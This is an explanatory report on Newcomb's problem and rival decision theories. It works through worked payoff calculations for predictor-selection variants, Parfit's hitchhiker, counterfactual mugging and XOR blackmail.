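# Selection effects in Newcomb-style problems: whether a policy can change which situations a predictor visits

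## Newcomb's problem and the decision theories that disagree about it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Some time earlier, a highly accurate Predictor, which many authors call Omega, predicted what the agent would do. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and the Predictor has gone by the time the agent chooses.

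| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a Californian physicist, devised the problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal, and wrote about it in his dissertation. It became widely known among philosophers through Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), which used it to show that two respectable rules can conflict. Dominance favours an act that does better whatever the state of the world. Expected utility favours the act with the highest average payoff, weighting each outcome by its probability. In the table, two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both columns, so dominance favours it. Expected utility favours one-boxing, because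 nearly everyone who one-boxes gets $1 million, while nearly everyone who two-boxes gets only $1,000.

People have never agreed on the answer. Martin Gardner put the problem to the readers of *Scientific American* in 1973, and *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (Gardner, 1974) printed Nozick's report on the first 148 letters that tried to resolve it. Of the letter writers, 89 would take only the opaque box, 37 would take both, and most of the rest thought the set-up impossible. Professional philosophers lean towards taking both boxes. In a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of them chose both and 31.2% chose one.

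### What CDT and EDT recommend

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it should choose the act that it would be the best news to learn it had chosen, given what it already knows. Both theories multiply payoffs by probabilities and add the results, but they use different probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the CDT sum as an act's efficacy and the EDT sum as its auspiciousness.

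*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a Predictor that is right 99% of the time. We use the same figure here and let dollars stand for utility. If an EDT agent learned that it had one-boxed, it should believe the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it learned that it had two-boxed, that probability should be 0.01. Two-boxing is therefore worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent one-boxes.

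The estimate changes with the act because the act is evidence about what the box contains. Someone who knew which act the agent had performed would revise their opinion of the box, and under EDT the agent should choose in light of that revised opinion. This does not mean that taking one box puts money into it. The Predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss for EDT to favor one-boxing. With accuracy r, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × r and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − r). The two are equal at r = 0.5005, a threshold that many of Gardner's correspondents also worked out.

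A CDT agent starts with some probability p that the box is full. The Predictor has already acted, and the agent's choice cannot affect the box's contents, so the probability that the box would be full is p whether the agent were to one-box or two-box. One-boxing is therefore worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so CDT recommends it whatever the agent believes about the box. Raising the Predictor's accuracy to 100% does not change this, because accuracy affects only p.

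A CDT agent can accurately estimate how much it will win. If it can foresee that it will two-box, it will set p near 0.01, which gives expected values of $10,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Nozick made the same point about the letter-writers who took both boxes, who expected to end up with $1,000 and still thought it the best choice. The two theories can therefore agree on the value of two-boxing and disagree only about the value of one-boxing. CDT's $10,000 is what the agent would expect to get if it left the $1,000 behind and everything else stayed as it probably is. EDT's $990,000 is what an observer should expect an agent to get after learning that it left the $1,000 behind.

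### Acts and policies

Instead of choosing a single act, an agent can choose a policy, a rule for what to do given each thing it might observe. In the standard problem this makes no difference, because the agent sees nothing that bears on the opaque box, so the policy specifies only one act. It matters when the agent can commit to one-boxing before the Predictor examines it. Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* points out that even causal decision theorists would then advise the agent to commit, since the commitment causes the Predictor to fill the box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some causal decision theorists hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but irrational to one-box when the time comes.

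Two newer theories are meant to remove that split. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. If the procedure returns "one-box", the agent takes one box, and the Predictor, which modelled the same procedure, has very probably filled it. The expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, as they are under EDT, but FDT doesn't treat the act as evidence of what the box contains.

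Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that looked best before it took any observation into account. Wei Dai sketched the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong. Dai's agent knows its own source code, treats the world as a program that calls this code, and considers how the program would run for each output the code might return.

Dai later changed what the agent chooses, and *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) states both versions formally. In the earlier version, the agent receives an input and searches for the best output for that input alone. In the revised version, it picks the mapping from inputs to outputs with the highest expected utility, then gives the output that the mapping assigns to the input it received. This report calls such a mapping a policy. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a form of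 FDT that ranks policies, although the equations in their paper rank acts, and they expect the difference to matter only in certain problems with several agents.

### Before and after an observation

An agent can ask which policy had the highest expected value before it learned anything (the policy's ex ante value) or which act has the highest expected value now. The two questions have different answers in Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, where both boxes are transparent. The Predictor has put $1 million in the second box if and only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in the first. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

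Suppose two policies differ only in what the agent does on seeing that both boxes are full. If the second box is empty, an agent following either policy takes the $1,000. The Predictor is again right 99% of the time. An agent whose policy is to leave the $1,000 finds the second box full with probability 0.99, so the policy's ex ante value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent whose policy is to take both boxes finds it full with probability 0.01, so that policy's ex ante value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Once the agent sees that both boxes are full, the probabilities no longer enter the comparison. Taking both yields $1,001,000, and taking only the second yields $1,000,000. Leaving the $1,000 is then the worse act by $1,000, even though the policy that requires it is better ex ante by $979,010.

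EDT recommends taking one box in the standard problem, but here it joins CDT in recommending both, because once the agent has seen the million, its act tells it nothing more about the box. FDT and UDT recommend leaving the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue an agent dying in the desert only if she expects the agent to pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. She detects lies with 99% accuracy but cannot enforce the payment, and once in the city, the agent gains nothing by paying.

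Many people who would take both transparent boxes think that the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the discrepancy to framing and conclude that such unstable intuitions deserve little trust. They also concede that the hitchhiker case has moral overtones. This makes the case less useful to them, since someone may think the hitchhiker should pay because the driver saved a life and was promised payment. Neither fact is a reason to take only one transparent box.

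Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging in 2009. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100 and the outcome depends on a coin toss. On heads, Omega asks for the $100. On tails, Omega pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. If Omega predicts perfectly, a policy of paying leaves the agent with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. A policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way. But the agent decides after seeing heads, when it knows it has missed the only outcome in which a policy of paying gains anything. A UDT agent still pays. The LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that CDT and EDT agents both refuse at that point, though both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

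Both sides calculate correctly in these cases. An agent that updates on what it sees gives zero weight to the possibilities it has ruled out, which is ordinarily the point of learning. An updateless agent keeps giving those possibilities their original weight, on the ground that a prediction of its behavior connects what it does in the situation it observes to what happens in the others.

### Three meanings of "my choice affects X"

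Much of the disagreement is about what it means for an act to "affect" something. In the plainest, causal sense, an act affects an outcome if it sets off a chain of events that leads to that outcome. Taking the transparent box affects the agent's wealth in this sense, but not the prediction, which was made earlier. A commitment made before the Predictor examines the agent does affect the prediction.

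An act can be evidence for a state that it does not cause. Nozick's example is a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and the gene for it also produces a tendency toward scholarship. The son would mildly prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but he reasons that becoming an academic would show that he probably has the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick thought this reasoning absurd, because the choice changes the son's estimate of who his father is but not who his father is. He concluded that a correlation between act and state is not enough to set dominance aside. Defenders of EDT have built versions that avoid this kind of result, but according to Yudkowsky and Soares, two of the best-known repairs also make EDT two-box in Newcomb's problem.

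The remaining meaning is that the same procedure computes both X and the act. Two working calculators given 6288 + 1048 will both show 7336. Neither causes the other's answer, but they agree because both compute the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, and count causal dependence as a special case of it. A Predictor that models the agent's reasoning has this relation to the agent. A gene does not model anyone's reasoning, so an FDT agent can one-box in Newcomb's problem and still go to graduate school in the son's place.

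The three theories maximise different expected values, written E, of the payoff V. EDT maximises E(V | act = a), the expected payoff given that the agent performs a. CDT maximises E(V | do(act = a)), where "do" means setting the act to a in a model of the world and recomputing only what the act causally affects. FDT maximises E(V | do(output = a)), which sets the output of the decision procedure to a and recomputes everything that depends on it, including the prediction.

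FDT's formula is the least secure of the three. It depends on what would follow if a procedure returned something it does not return, which is rather like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 came to something else. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such questions, and they describe working out which things depend on a procedure in this way as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Applying the formula also requires knowing how the Predictor works. A Predictor that modelled the agent's deliberation and one that relied on some inherited trait might both be right 99% of the time. An EDT agent would treat them alike, while an FDT agent would one-box only for the first.

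### What the standard story takes for granted

Versions of the problem vary in how much they explain about the Predictor's methods, but they offer almost nothing on how it comes to be dealing with a particular agent. Nozick asks the reader to suppose a being with great predictive powers, without explaining how the agent came to face it. In Yudkowsky's essay, "Omega selects a human being", but no basis for the selection is given. In Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in an online reference work, the alien "has offered some people" the choice, but the entry doesn't explain which people or why. Omega's record in Yudkowsky's essay, 100 correct predictions out of 100, covers only people whom Omega picked.

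The standard story doesn't give the probability, v, that the Predictor visits the agent. This omission doesn't affect the usual dispute, which takes v to be the same whatever the agent's policy. Before any visit, a policy of one-boxing is then worth $990,000 × v and a policy of two-boxing $11,000 × v, so one-boxing is worth more for every v above zero, and discussion can start after the boxes have been set out. But if the Predictor also used its forecast to decide whom to visit, v would differ between the two policies, and comparing them would require both values.

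## The argument that a policy can bring the predictor

Suppose that Omega predicts what an agent would do if visited, and uses that prediction to decide whether to visit. The agent's policy then matters even if the two never meet, because it bears on whether they meet. An agent that wants a visit seems to have a reason to adopt whatever policy Omega favours, and perhaps a reason to stick to that policy when Omega arrives.

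A convenient name for this reasoning is the summoning argument. The name is only a label, and nothing in the argument requires the agent to send Omega a signal. It has four premises:

1. Omega comes or stays away according to what it predicts the agent would do if it came.
2. The prediction tracks the agent's policy.
3. The chance of a visit therefore differs between policies.
4. An agent should judge policies by their ex ante value, calculated before it learns whether Omega will visit.

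The conclusion is that the agent should adopt the policy that leads Omega to visit, and should keep to it once Omega has come. Many people accept the advice to adopt the policy but reject the advice to keep to it.

### What the premises require

The premise about Omega's behavior is a stipulation, like the rule for filling the boxes, and no decision theory rejects it. Someone may doubt that such predictors are the ones an agent should prepare for, but that is a doubt about the world. The premise should refer to what the agent would do if Omega came, because that has a definite answer for everyone. Suppose instead that Omega came only if it predicted that the agent *will* one-box. An agent that Omega never visits takes no boxes, so Omega could predict that any given agent, even a determined one-boxer, will not one-box, then stay away and be right. The rule would therefore not settle whom Omega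 visits.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) finds a related fault in some statements of the transparent-box problem, in which Omega fills the box if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box. If the agent follows the rule "one-box if and only if the million is absent", Omega's prediction will be wrong whether or not it fills the box. Omega can avoid this by predicting how the agent would respond to seeing a full box. The paper recommends treating an accurate prediction as depending on the agent's decision rule, or policy, and not on the decision alone. This dependence may be causal, logical or evidential, so the recommendation doesn't favour any one decision theory.

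Topper (2020) points out in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that a decision procedure would return the same result if given an identical problem at another place or time. If Omega can work through the agent's procedure, it can learn the answer before the agent gives it, which is a reason to expect its prediction to track the agent's policy.

A prediction can also track a policy only partially. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) models an agent that one-boxes with probability p and a predictor of accuracy α that reads the agent's policy. The predictor expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). If α is 1, that probability is p. If α is 0.5, it is one half whatever the policy, so the prediction doesn't track the policy at all. In the paper's test, the opaque box held $10 if the predictor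 expected one-boxing, and the other box held $1, so the best policy changes from two-boxing to one-boxing when α passes 0.55. The learning agent consistently found the best policy as α varied.

If Omega's visits depend on its forecasts and its forecasts track policies, then Omega visits agents with different policies at different rates. All of the theories are consistent with this as a fact about a population of agents, but they differ on what it means for an agent making a choice.

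Under CDT, the agent can change its chance of a visit only by acting before Omega makes its prediction. After that, the chance is fixed, and CDT rejects the premise that it differs between the policies the agent could still choose. Under EDT, the agent's policy remains evidence about the prediction until the agent learns whether Omega has come. EDT rejects the use of ex ante value after that point, because it evaluates acts in light of everything the agent knows. UDT accepts all four premises at every stage. FDT does too, provided that Omega makes its prediction by modelling the agent's decision procedure.

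*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the agent and the predictor as influencing each other. A powerful predictor can control an agent by selecting which of the consistent possibilities comes about, but the agent chooses the pattern of responses that determines which possibilities are consistent. In Newcomb's problem, Omega decides who gets to choose between the boxes but cannot change how each agent chooses.

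Causal decision theorists can accept the advice to adopt the policy if there is time, as they can in the standard problem. A footnote in *Newcomb University* lists a similar reply on behalf of an agent whose reasoning repeatedly leads it to get electric shocks from a device. The reply is that anyone who expects to be near many such devices would benefit from becoming the sort of person who keeps their fingers out of them.

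Yudkowsky and Soares use precommitment to argue that an agent who should adopt a policy should also act on it. If it is rational to precommit to an act, they argue, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had precommitted. They object that, under CDT, an agent should stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in any that have already begun. Some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept this and hold that such inconsistency over time is rational. The dispute about the summoning argument is therefore mostly about its last premise, and in particular about whether ex ante value still matters after the agent has left the ex ante position.

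### Calculating the ex ante value of a policy

If the chance of a visit depends on the policy, an agent needs a formula that counts both the visits and what happens at them:

V(π) = Σ P(s) [v(π, s) · U(π, s, visit) + (1 − v(π, s)) · U(s, no visit)]

Here π is a policy and V(π) is its ex ante value. The state s is a fact about the world that the agent doesn't know and that its policy doesn't affect, and P(s) is the probability the agent gives to s before it observes anything. The sum Σ is over all possible states. v(π, s) is the chance that Omega visits an agent with policy π in state s, so 1 − v(π, s) is the chance that it doesn't. U(π, s, visit) is the payoff to an agent that follows π when Omega visits, and U(s, no visit) is the payoff if Omega doesn't visit.

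Writing P(s) and U(s, no visit) without π assumes that neither depends on the policy. Under the first assumption, a policy can change who receives a visit without changing the facts that a visitor might report. This matters in XOR blackmail, where a policy affects whether a letter arrives but not the bad news in it. The second assumption holds because the policies in question differ only in what the agent does when Omega comes.

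The ordinary formula for an act's expected utility has a similar form. Topper writes the probability of each outcome as conditional on background information x, and the summoning argument depends on what x includes. If x includes the fact that Omega has come, v becomes 1 for every policy and the no-visit term disappears, leaving only the payoffs at a visit to compare. Judging a policy by its ex ante value means leaving the visit out of x.

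A policy may also randomise between acts, and the best policy may be one that does. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives an example in which an agent can either pay $1 to take one of two boxes or decline both. If a predictor expects the agent to take one box, it puts $3 in the other. If it expects the agent to decline, it puts the $3 in a box at random, and if it expects the agent to randomise, it leaves both empty. It predicts each option with a probability equal to the fourth power of the agent's probability of taking that option, and otherwise predicts that the agent will randomise.

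An agent that always buys the same box loses $1, and one that never buys gets nothing. An agent that buys with a small probability p does slightly better than either, because the predictor usually expects it to decline, so there is usually $3 in one of the boxes. The policy's ex ante value is very close to −p + 1.5p(1 − p)⁴, which peaks at about 1.1 cents when p is about 4.6%. So a predictor that tracks policies can reward a mixture of acts more than any act in it.

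### The visit-only case

In the simplest case that illustrates the summoning argument, Omega visits 10% of the people it expects to one-box and nobody else. Its predictions are 99% accurate. At every visit, the opaque box holds $1,000,000 and the transparent box holds $1,000. People Omega doesn't visit get nothing. The prediction affects only whether Omega visits, not what the boxes contain.

To fit this to the formula, suppose a draw gives each person a 10% chance of being eligible for a visit. The two states of the world are then that the agent is eligible and that the agent is not, and the agent's policy does not affect which is actual. If the agent is eligible, Omega visits with probability 0.99 if the agent's policy is to one-box and 0.01 if it is to two-box. If the agent is not eligible, Omega never visits. The ex ante value of one-boxing is 0.1 × [0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0] + 0.9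 × $0 = $99,000. For two-boxing, it is 0.1 × [0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0] + 0.9 × $0 = $1,001.

| Policy | Overall chance of a visit | Payoff at a visit | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 0.099 | $1,000,000 | $99,000 |
| Two-boxing | 0.001 | $1,001,000 | $1,001 |

One-boxing is ahead by $97,999 in expectation. The extra visits add 0.098 × $1,000,000 = $98,000. The extra $1,000 that a two-boxer takes at a visit reduces this lead by only $1, because Omega visits a two-boxer one time in a thousand. Once Omega has come, however, the opaque box is certainly full, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.

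Let v₁ be the chance of a visit under one-boxing and v₂ the chance under two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher ex ante value if v₁ × $1,000,000 > v₂ × $1,001,000, that is, if v₁ is more than 1.001 times v₂. In the visit-only case, v₁ is 99 times v₂, but a very slight preference for predicted one-boxers would be enough. If Omega visited 10% of predicted one-boxers and 9.9% of predicted two-boxers, again with a full box each time, one-boxing would be worth $99,990 ex ante and two-boxing about $99,109.

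The same condition determines how accurate Omega must be for one-boxing to win. If Omega visits only predicted one-boxers and is right with probability r, a one-boxer's chance of a visit is r/(1 − r) times a two-boxer's, and one-boxing wins if r is above about 0.50025. The 10% rate cancels out. In the standard problem the threshold is 0.5005, about twice as far above one half, because a two-boxer there collects the transparent $1,000 whatever Omega predicted, rather than only when Omega visits.

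Randomising doesn't help in this case. Under the rule for partial tracking in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an agent that one-boxes with probability p has a 0.098p + 0.001 chance of a visit from Omega and expects $1,001,000 − $1,000p if Omega comes. The product of the two is the agent's ex ante value, which increases with p from $1,001 at p = 0 to $99,000 at p = 1. For an agent that decides by tossing a fair coin at a visit, it is $50,025.

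The 99% accuracy must be measured over everyone Omega assesses, including those it never visits. Its accuracy among the people it visits could be very different. If half the population would one-box, 99% of the people Omega visits will take one box. If only one person in a hundred would, half the people it visits will be two-boxers, because Omega's mistakes about the many two-boxers are as numerous as its correct predictions about the few one-boxers. An observer who saw only the visits would then conclude that Omega predicts no better than chance.

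The case also only partly fits the definition of a Newcomb problem. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) allows restrictions on who takes part, provided they don't exclude everyone who would end up making one of the two choices. If Omega were perfectly accurate, the visiting rule would exclude every two-boxer. At 99% accuracy, Omega still visits a few two-boxers, so both choices occur. Even then, the visit-only case is related to Newcomb's problem but isn't an instance of it, because the opaque box is full whatever the visited agent does.

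### Before the prediction, after it and after the visit

An agent could face the choice at any of three moments: before Omega makes its prediction, after the prediction but before the agent knows whether Omega will visit, or after Omega has arrived. Suppose that at each moment the agent can bindingly commit to what it will do at a visit, and that Omega's forecast takes any such commitment into account.

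| Theory | Before the prediction | After the prediction, no news of a visit | After the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | One-box: $99,000 against $1,001 | Two-box: ahead by $1,000 × the chance of a visit | Two-box: $1,001,000 against $1,000,000 |
| EDT | One-box: $99,000 against $1,001 | One-box: $99,000 against $1,001 | Two-box: $1,001,000 against $1,000,000 |
| UDT | One-box: $99,000 against $1,001 | One-box: $99,000 against $1,001 | One-box: $99,000 against $1,001 |

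Before Omega makes its prediction, the theories agree on making a binding choice to one-box. That choice causes Omega to expect one-boxing, so even a CDT agent would make it, and would pay up to $97,999 for the chance.

CDT's advice changes once Omega has made the forecast. Let q be the probability the agent assigns to a visit. Since nothing the agent does now affects q, binding itself to one-box is worth q × $1,000,000 and binding itself to two-box is worth q × $1,001,000. An agent that expects itself to two-box will set q at 0.001, so two-boxing is worth one dollar more. A critic will say that the agent gives up $97,999 to gain that dollar. A causal decision theorist will reply that the larger sum was no longer available, because Omega had already decided whether to come.

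EDT keeps recommending one-boxing through this middle period. If the agent learned that it had bound itself to one-box, it would conclude that Omega had probably foreseen this, and would estimate the chance of a visit at 0.099. If it learned that it had bound itself to two-box, it would estimate the chance at 0.001. Once the agent learns that Omega has come, this consideration no longer applies. The agent now knows that Omega predicted one-boxing and that the box is full. Two-boxing would then show only that Omega had made a mistake in the agent's favour.

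In the visit-only case, Omega's arrival reveals its prediction, much as a full transparent box does, so an EDT agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, an EDT agent standing in front of the boxes still one-boxes.

An EDT agent that cannot bind itself loses money by changing its mind. Omega can foresee that the agent would two-box if visited, so the chance of a visit is 0.001 and the agent's expected winnings are $1,001, the same as a CDT agent's. In this visit-only case, the agent's expected winnings would be $97,999 higher if it had to choose without finding out whether Omega had come. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an EDT agent facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. They count this against EDT because they accept a principle, common in economics, that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make it worse off.

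UDT gives the same answer at all three moments because it keeps the unvisited outcomes at their original weight, even after Omega has come. The main dispute is whether an agent should do this, and so act against its interest in the situation it is actually in.

FDT reaches the same verdict as UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss this visiting rule, but their treatment of transparent boxes extends to it. In their model, the prediction determines what the agent observes. An FDT agent that sees a full box asks what would follow if its procedure returned a given act *on seeing a full box*, and recomputes the probability of seeing one. In the visit-only case, the observation is a visit instead of a full box. If the procedure returns "one-box" on a visit, Omega comes with probability 0.099 and the expected payoff is $99,000, compared with 0.001 and $1,001 if it returns "two-box", so the FDT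 agent one-boxes.

One expression in their paper seems to conflict with this. For the transparent-box problem, it lists the observation of a full box among the things held fixed, and if the agent did hold it fixed, two-boxing would come out $1,000 ahead. But their general formula for FDT doesn't hold the observation fixed, and the calculation that follows the expression includes the cases where the box turns out to be empty. They also say, when discussing blackmail, that an FDT agent should consider that it might have observed something different had it acted differently. The verdict for the visit-only case depends on that idea, and anyone who thinks that an observation should be held fixed once it has been made will reject it.

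### Parfit's hitchhiker

The older case of the hitchhiker has the same structure as the summoning argument but does not involve Omega's odd habits. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He manages to stop the only other driver, a stranger, and promises him a great reward for a ride home. He has no money with him, so he can pay only when they arrive. He is also transparent, meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he tries to lie. He knows that he never denies himself anything for another's sake. Paying would be worse for him once he was home, so he knows that he would break his promise. The stranger can see this too and leaves him there.

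In effect, the driver stops only for people who will pay. Arriving home corresponds to a visit from Omega, because the agent has to act then and the forecast determines whether the agent gets there. By that point the benefit is secure, as the million is in the visit-only case, and keeping to the policy only costs money.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver is 99% accurate, the fare is $1,000, and death in the desert is equivalent to losing $1,000,000. If death counts as zero and survival as $1,000,000, then before the driver makes a prediction, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

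| | Visit-only case | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| What the forecast settles | Whether Omega comes | Whether the driver takes the agent to the city |
| What the agent gains by it | $1,000,000 in the box | Survival, worth $1,000,000 |
| Cost of keeping to the policy | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Ex ante value of keeping to it | $99,000 | $989,010 |
| Ex ante value of not keeping to it | $1,001 | $10,000 |

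CDT and EDT both recommend refusing to pay in the city, just as they both recommend taking two boxes after Omega's visit. In the online entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the CDT agent "dies in the desert" because it already knows how its future self will reason. A sincere intention to pay would not be enough if the agent would drop it on arrival. The driver in the entry asks whether the agent has really thought through what it will do, and whether it is trying to think one thing now while knowing that it will think another in the city. These questions are about the agent's policy, which the driver has to look past the present intention to predict accurately.

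According to the entry, a driver who was only fairly good at reading faces could pose the same problem, as long as the agent values the improvement in its chance of survival at more than $1,000. With the numbers above, paying is the better policy if it increases the chance of rescue by more than about one part in a thousand. A driver whose judgements were right just over 50.025% of the time would be accurate enough.

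The two cases differ in ways that affect how persuasive they are. The driver has an ordinary motive for treating payers and non-payers differently, since she wants the $1,000. Omega gives its money away, and nothing in the story explains why it should prefer one-boxers. The hitchhiker also knows that someone is assessing it, so even a CDT agent in that position would make a binding promise on the spot if it could. In the visit-only case, most of the people Omega assesses never hear of it, so a CDT agent would have to anticipate such a being to commit itself in time.

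The blog post *against newcomb* (2025) quotes a 2011 LessWrong post in which a user called SilasBarta tries to say what all such cases have in common. In each, the agent would be in a position to enjoy some larger benefit only if it were disposed to harm itself in certain outcomes. In the hitchhiker's case, the benefit is the rescue and the harm is the payment. SilasBarta allowed the benefit to be probabilistic, so the description also covers a one-boxer whom Omega visits only 9.9% of the time. The blogger quotes the passage to attack it, and denies that anything in the world is like Newcomb's problem. The blogger thus disputes the premise that such predictors exist but does not challenge the calculation.

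An agent may also want a predictor to stay away. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an artificial agent that trades on the stock market and a researcher who can predict it perfectly from its source code. The researcher has written a virus that will crash the market, costing each of them at least $150 million, unless the agent wires the researcher $100 million within 24 hours. The researcher is very averse to risk and will release the virus only if the agent seems almost certain to pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent's policy had been to refuse, the researcher would not have released the virus or demanded money.

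A policy of refusing is risky if the researcher can be wrong. Suppose the researcher's forecasts are right with probability r, and a forecast of payment always leads to an attack. A policy of paying then costs $100 million × r on average, and a policy of refusing costs $150 million × (1 − r), so refusing is better only if r is above 0.6. This threshold is much higher than the 0.50025 of the visit-only case because a refuser who is attacked by mistake loses 50% more than a payer who is attacked, while a one-boxer gives up only about a thousandth of what is in the two boxes.

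## A policy that changes when a letter arrives but not the bad news in it

The researcher with the virus causes the loss that makes the agent pay, but a predictor can also get money from an agent without causing or threatening any loss. In XOR blackmail, or the termite dilemma, a homeowner doesn't know whether to believe a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter stating that exactly one of two things is true: she will pay the predictor $1,000, or her house has termites. The predictor sends the letter if and only if that statement is true. The homeowner receives it and has to decide whether to pay.

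"XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which holds when exactly one of two statements is true. "Blackmail" is a loose description, since the predictor didn't put the termites there and wouldn't remove them for the money. Soares and Fallenstein published an earlier version, called Evidential Blackmail, about their stock-trading agent, and Yudkowsky and Soares retold it with termites.

### Four combinations, two for each policy

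The letter may or may not arrive, and the house may or may not have termites. If the predictor never errs, each policy leaves only two of these four combinations possible. If a payer's house has termites, both statements are true, so the predictor sends nothing. If a refuser's house is sound, both are false, so the predictor again sends nothing. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%.

| Combination | Policy of refusing | Policy of paying |
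|---|---|---|
| Letter, termites | 1%: loses $1,000,000 | Impossible |
| Letter, no termites | Impossible | 99%: loses $1,000 |
| No letter, termites | Impossible | 1%: loses $1,000,000 |
| No letter, no termites | 99%: loses nothing | Impossible |
| Expected cost | $10,000 | $10,990 |

Refusers get the letter 1% of the time and payers get it 99% of the time, but 1% of each group have termites. Paying costs $990 more on average, which is the $1,000 payment multiplied by the 99% chance of making it. More generally, if termites have probability p and the predictor asks for D dollars, paying costs (1 − p) × D more on average, so it is the worse policy for any p below 1, however much damage termites do.

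In the version with the trading agent, the agent gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the researcher asks for $100 million. A policy of refusing costs an expected $600,000, while a policy of paying costs an expected $100.2 million, nearly all of it paid to the researcher when there is no scandal.

### What the theories recommend once the letter is open

An EDT agent takes the letter as given and considers what it could infer from each act. If it learned that it was going to pay, it would conclude that the house was sound and that it would lose only the $1,000 payment. If it learned that it was going to refuse, it would conclude that the house had termites and that it would lose $1,000,000. Paying looks better by $999,000, so the agent pays. It would pay any sum below $1,000,000 for the same reason. If the predictor asked for $900,000, a policy of paying would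 have an expected cost of $901,000, compared with $10,000 for a policy of refusing.

The same agent would choose to refuse if it could fix its policy before any letter came. Its policy would then be no evidence about termites, so it would put their probability at 1% either way and expect to lose $10,990 if its policy was to pay and $10,000 if it was to refuse. Melas Kyriazi's lecture notes *XOR Blackmail* (2023) work through both calculations with a 10% chance of termites, a loss of 100 from termites and a demand for 10. The expected loss before the letter is 19 for paying and 10 for refusing, and after the letter it is 10 for paying and 100 for refusing.

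An EDT agent that knows it will pay if it receives a letter therefore has a reason to block letters. It would pay up to $990 for a reliable mail filter. If a letter still got through, the agent would pay the predictor and consider that the right choice.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for this to work. Yudkowsky and Soares assume an infallible predictor for simplicity, but suppose that the prior chance of termites is 1% and that the predictor forecasts the agent's response correctly 99% of the time, whether or not there are termites. An honest predictor would then have to write about its forecast, because it could no longer be certain what the agent would do. If an agent received the letter and refused to pay, the chance of termites would be exactly one half, because the predictor sends letters to refusers with termites as often as it mistakenly sends them to refusers without them.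 If the agent paid, the chance would be about one in ten thousand. Under EDT, the expected loss is $500,000 for refusing and about $1,102 for paying. An EDT agent would pay even if the predictor were right only 51.3% of the time.

CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, but for different reasons. A CDT agent reasons that the termites were either there or not before it read the letter, so paying can't affect them and would leave it $1,000 poorer whatever probability it gives to termites. An FDT agent reasons that the output of its decision procedure affects the predictor's forecast, and so whether the letter comes, but not whether there are termites. It refuses because the expected loss is $10,990 under a policy of paying and $10,000 under a policy of refusing. UDT also recommends refusing, because it compares the two policies as evaluated before the letter arrives.

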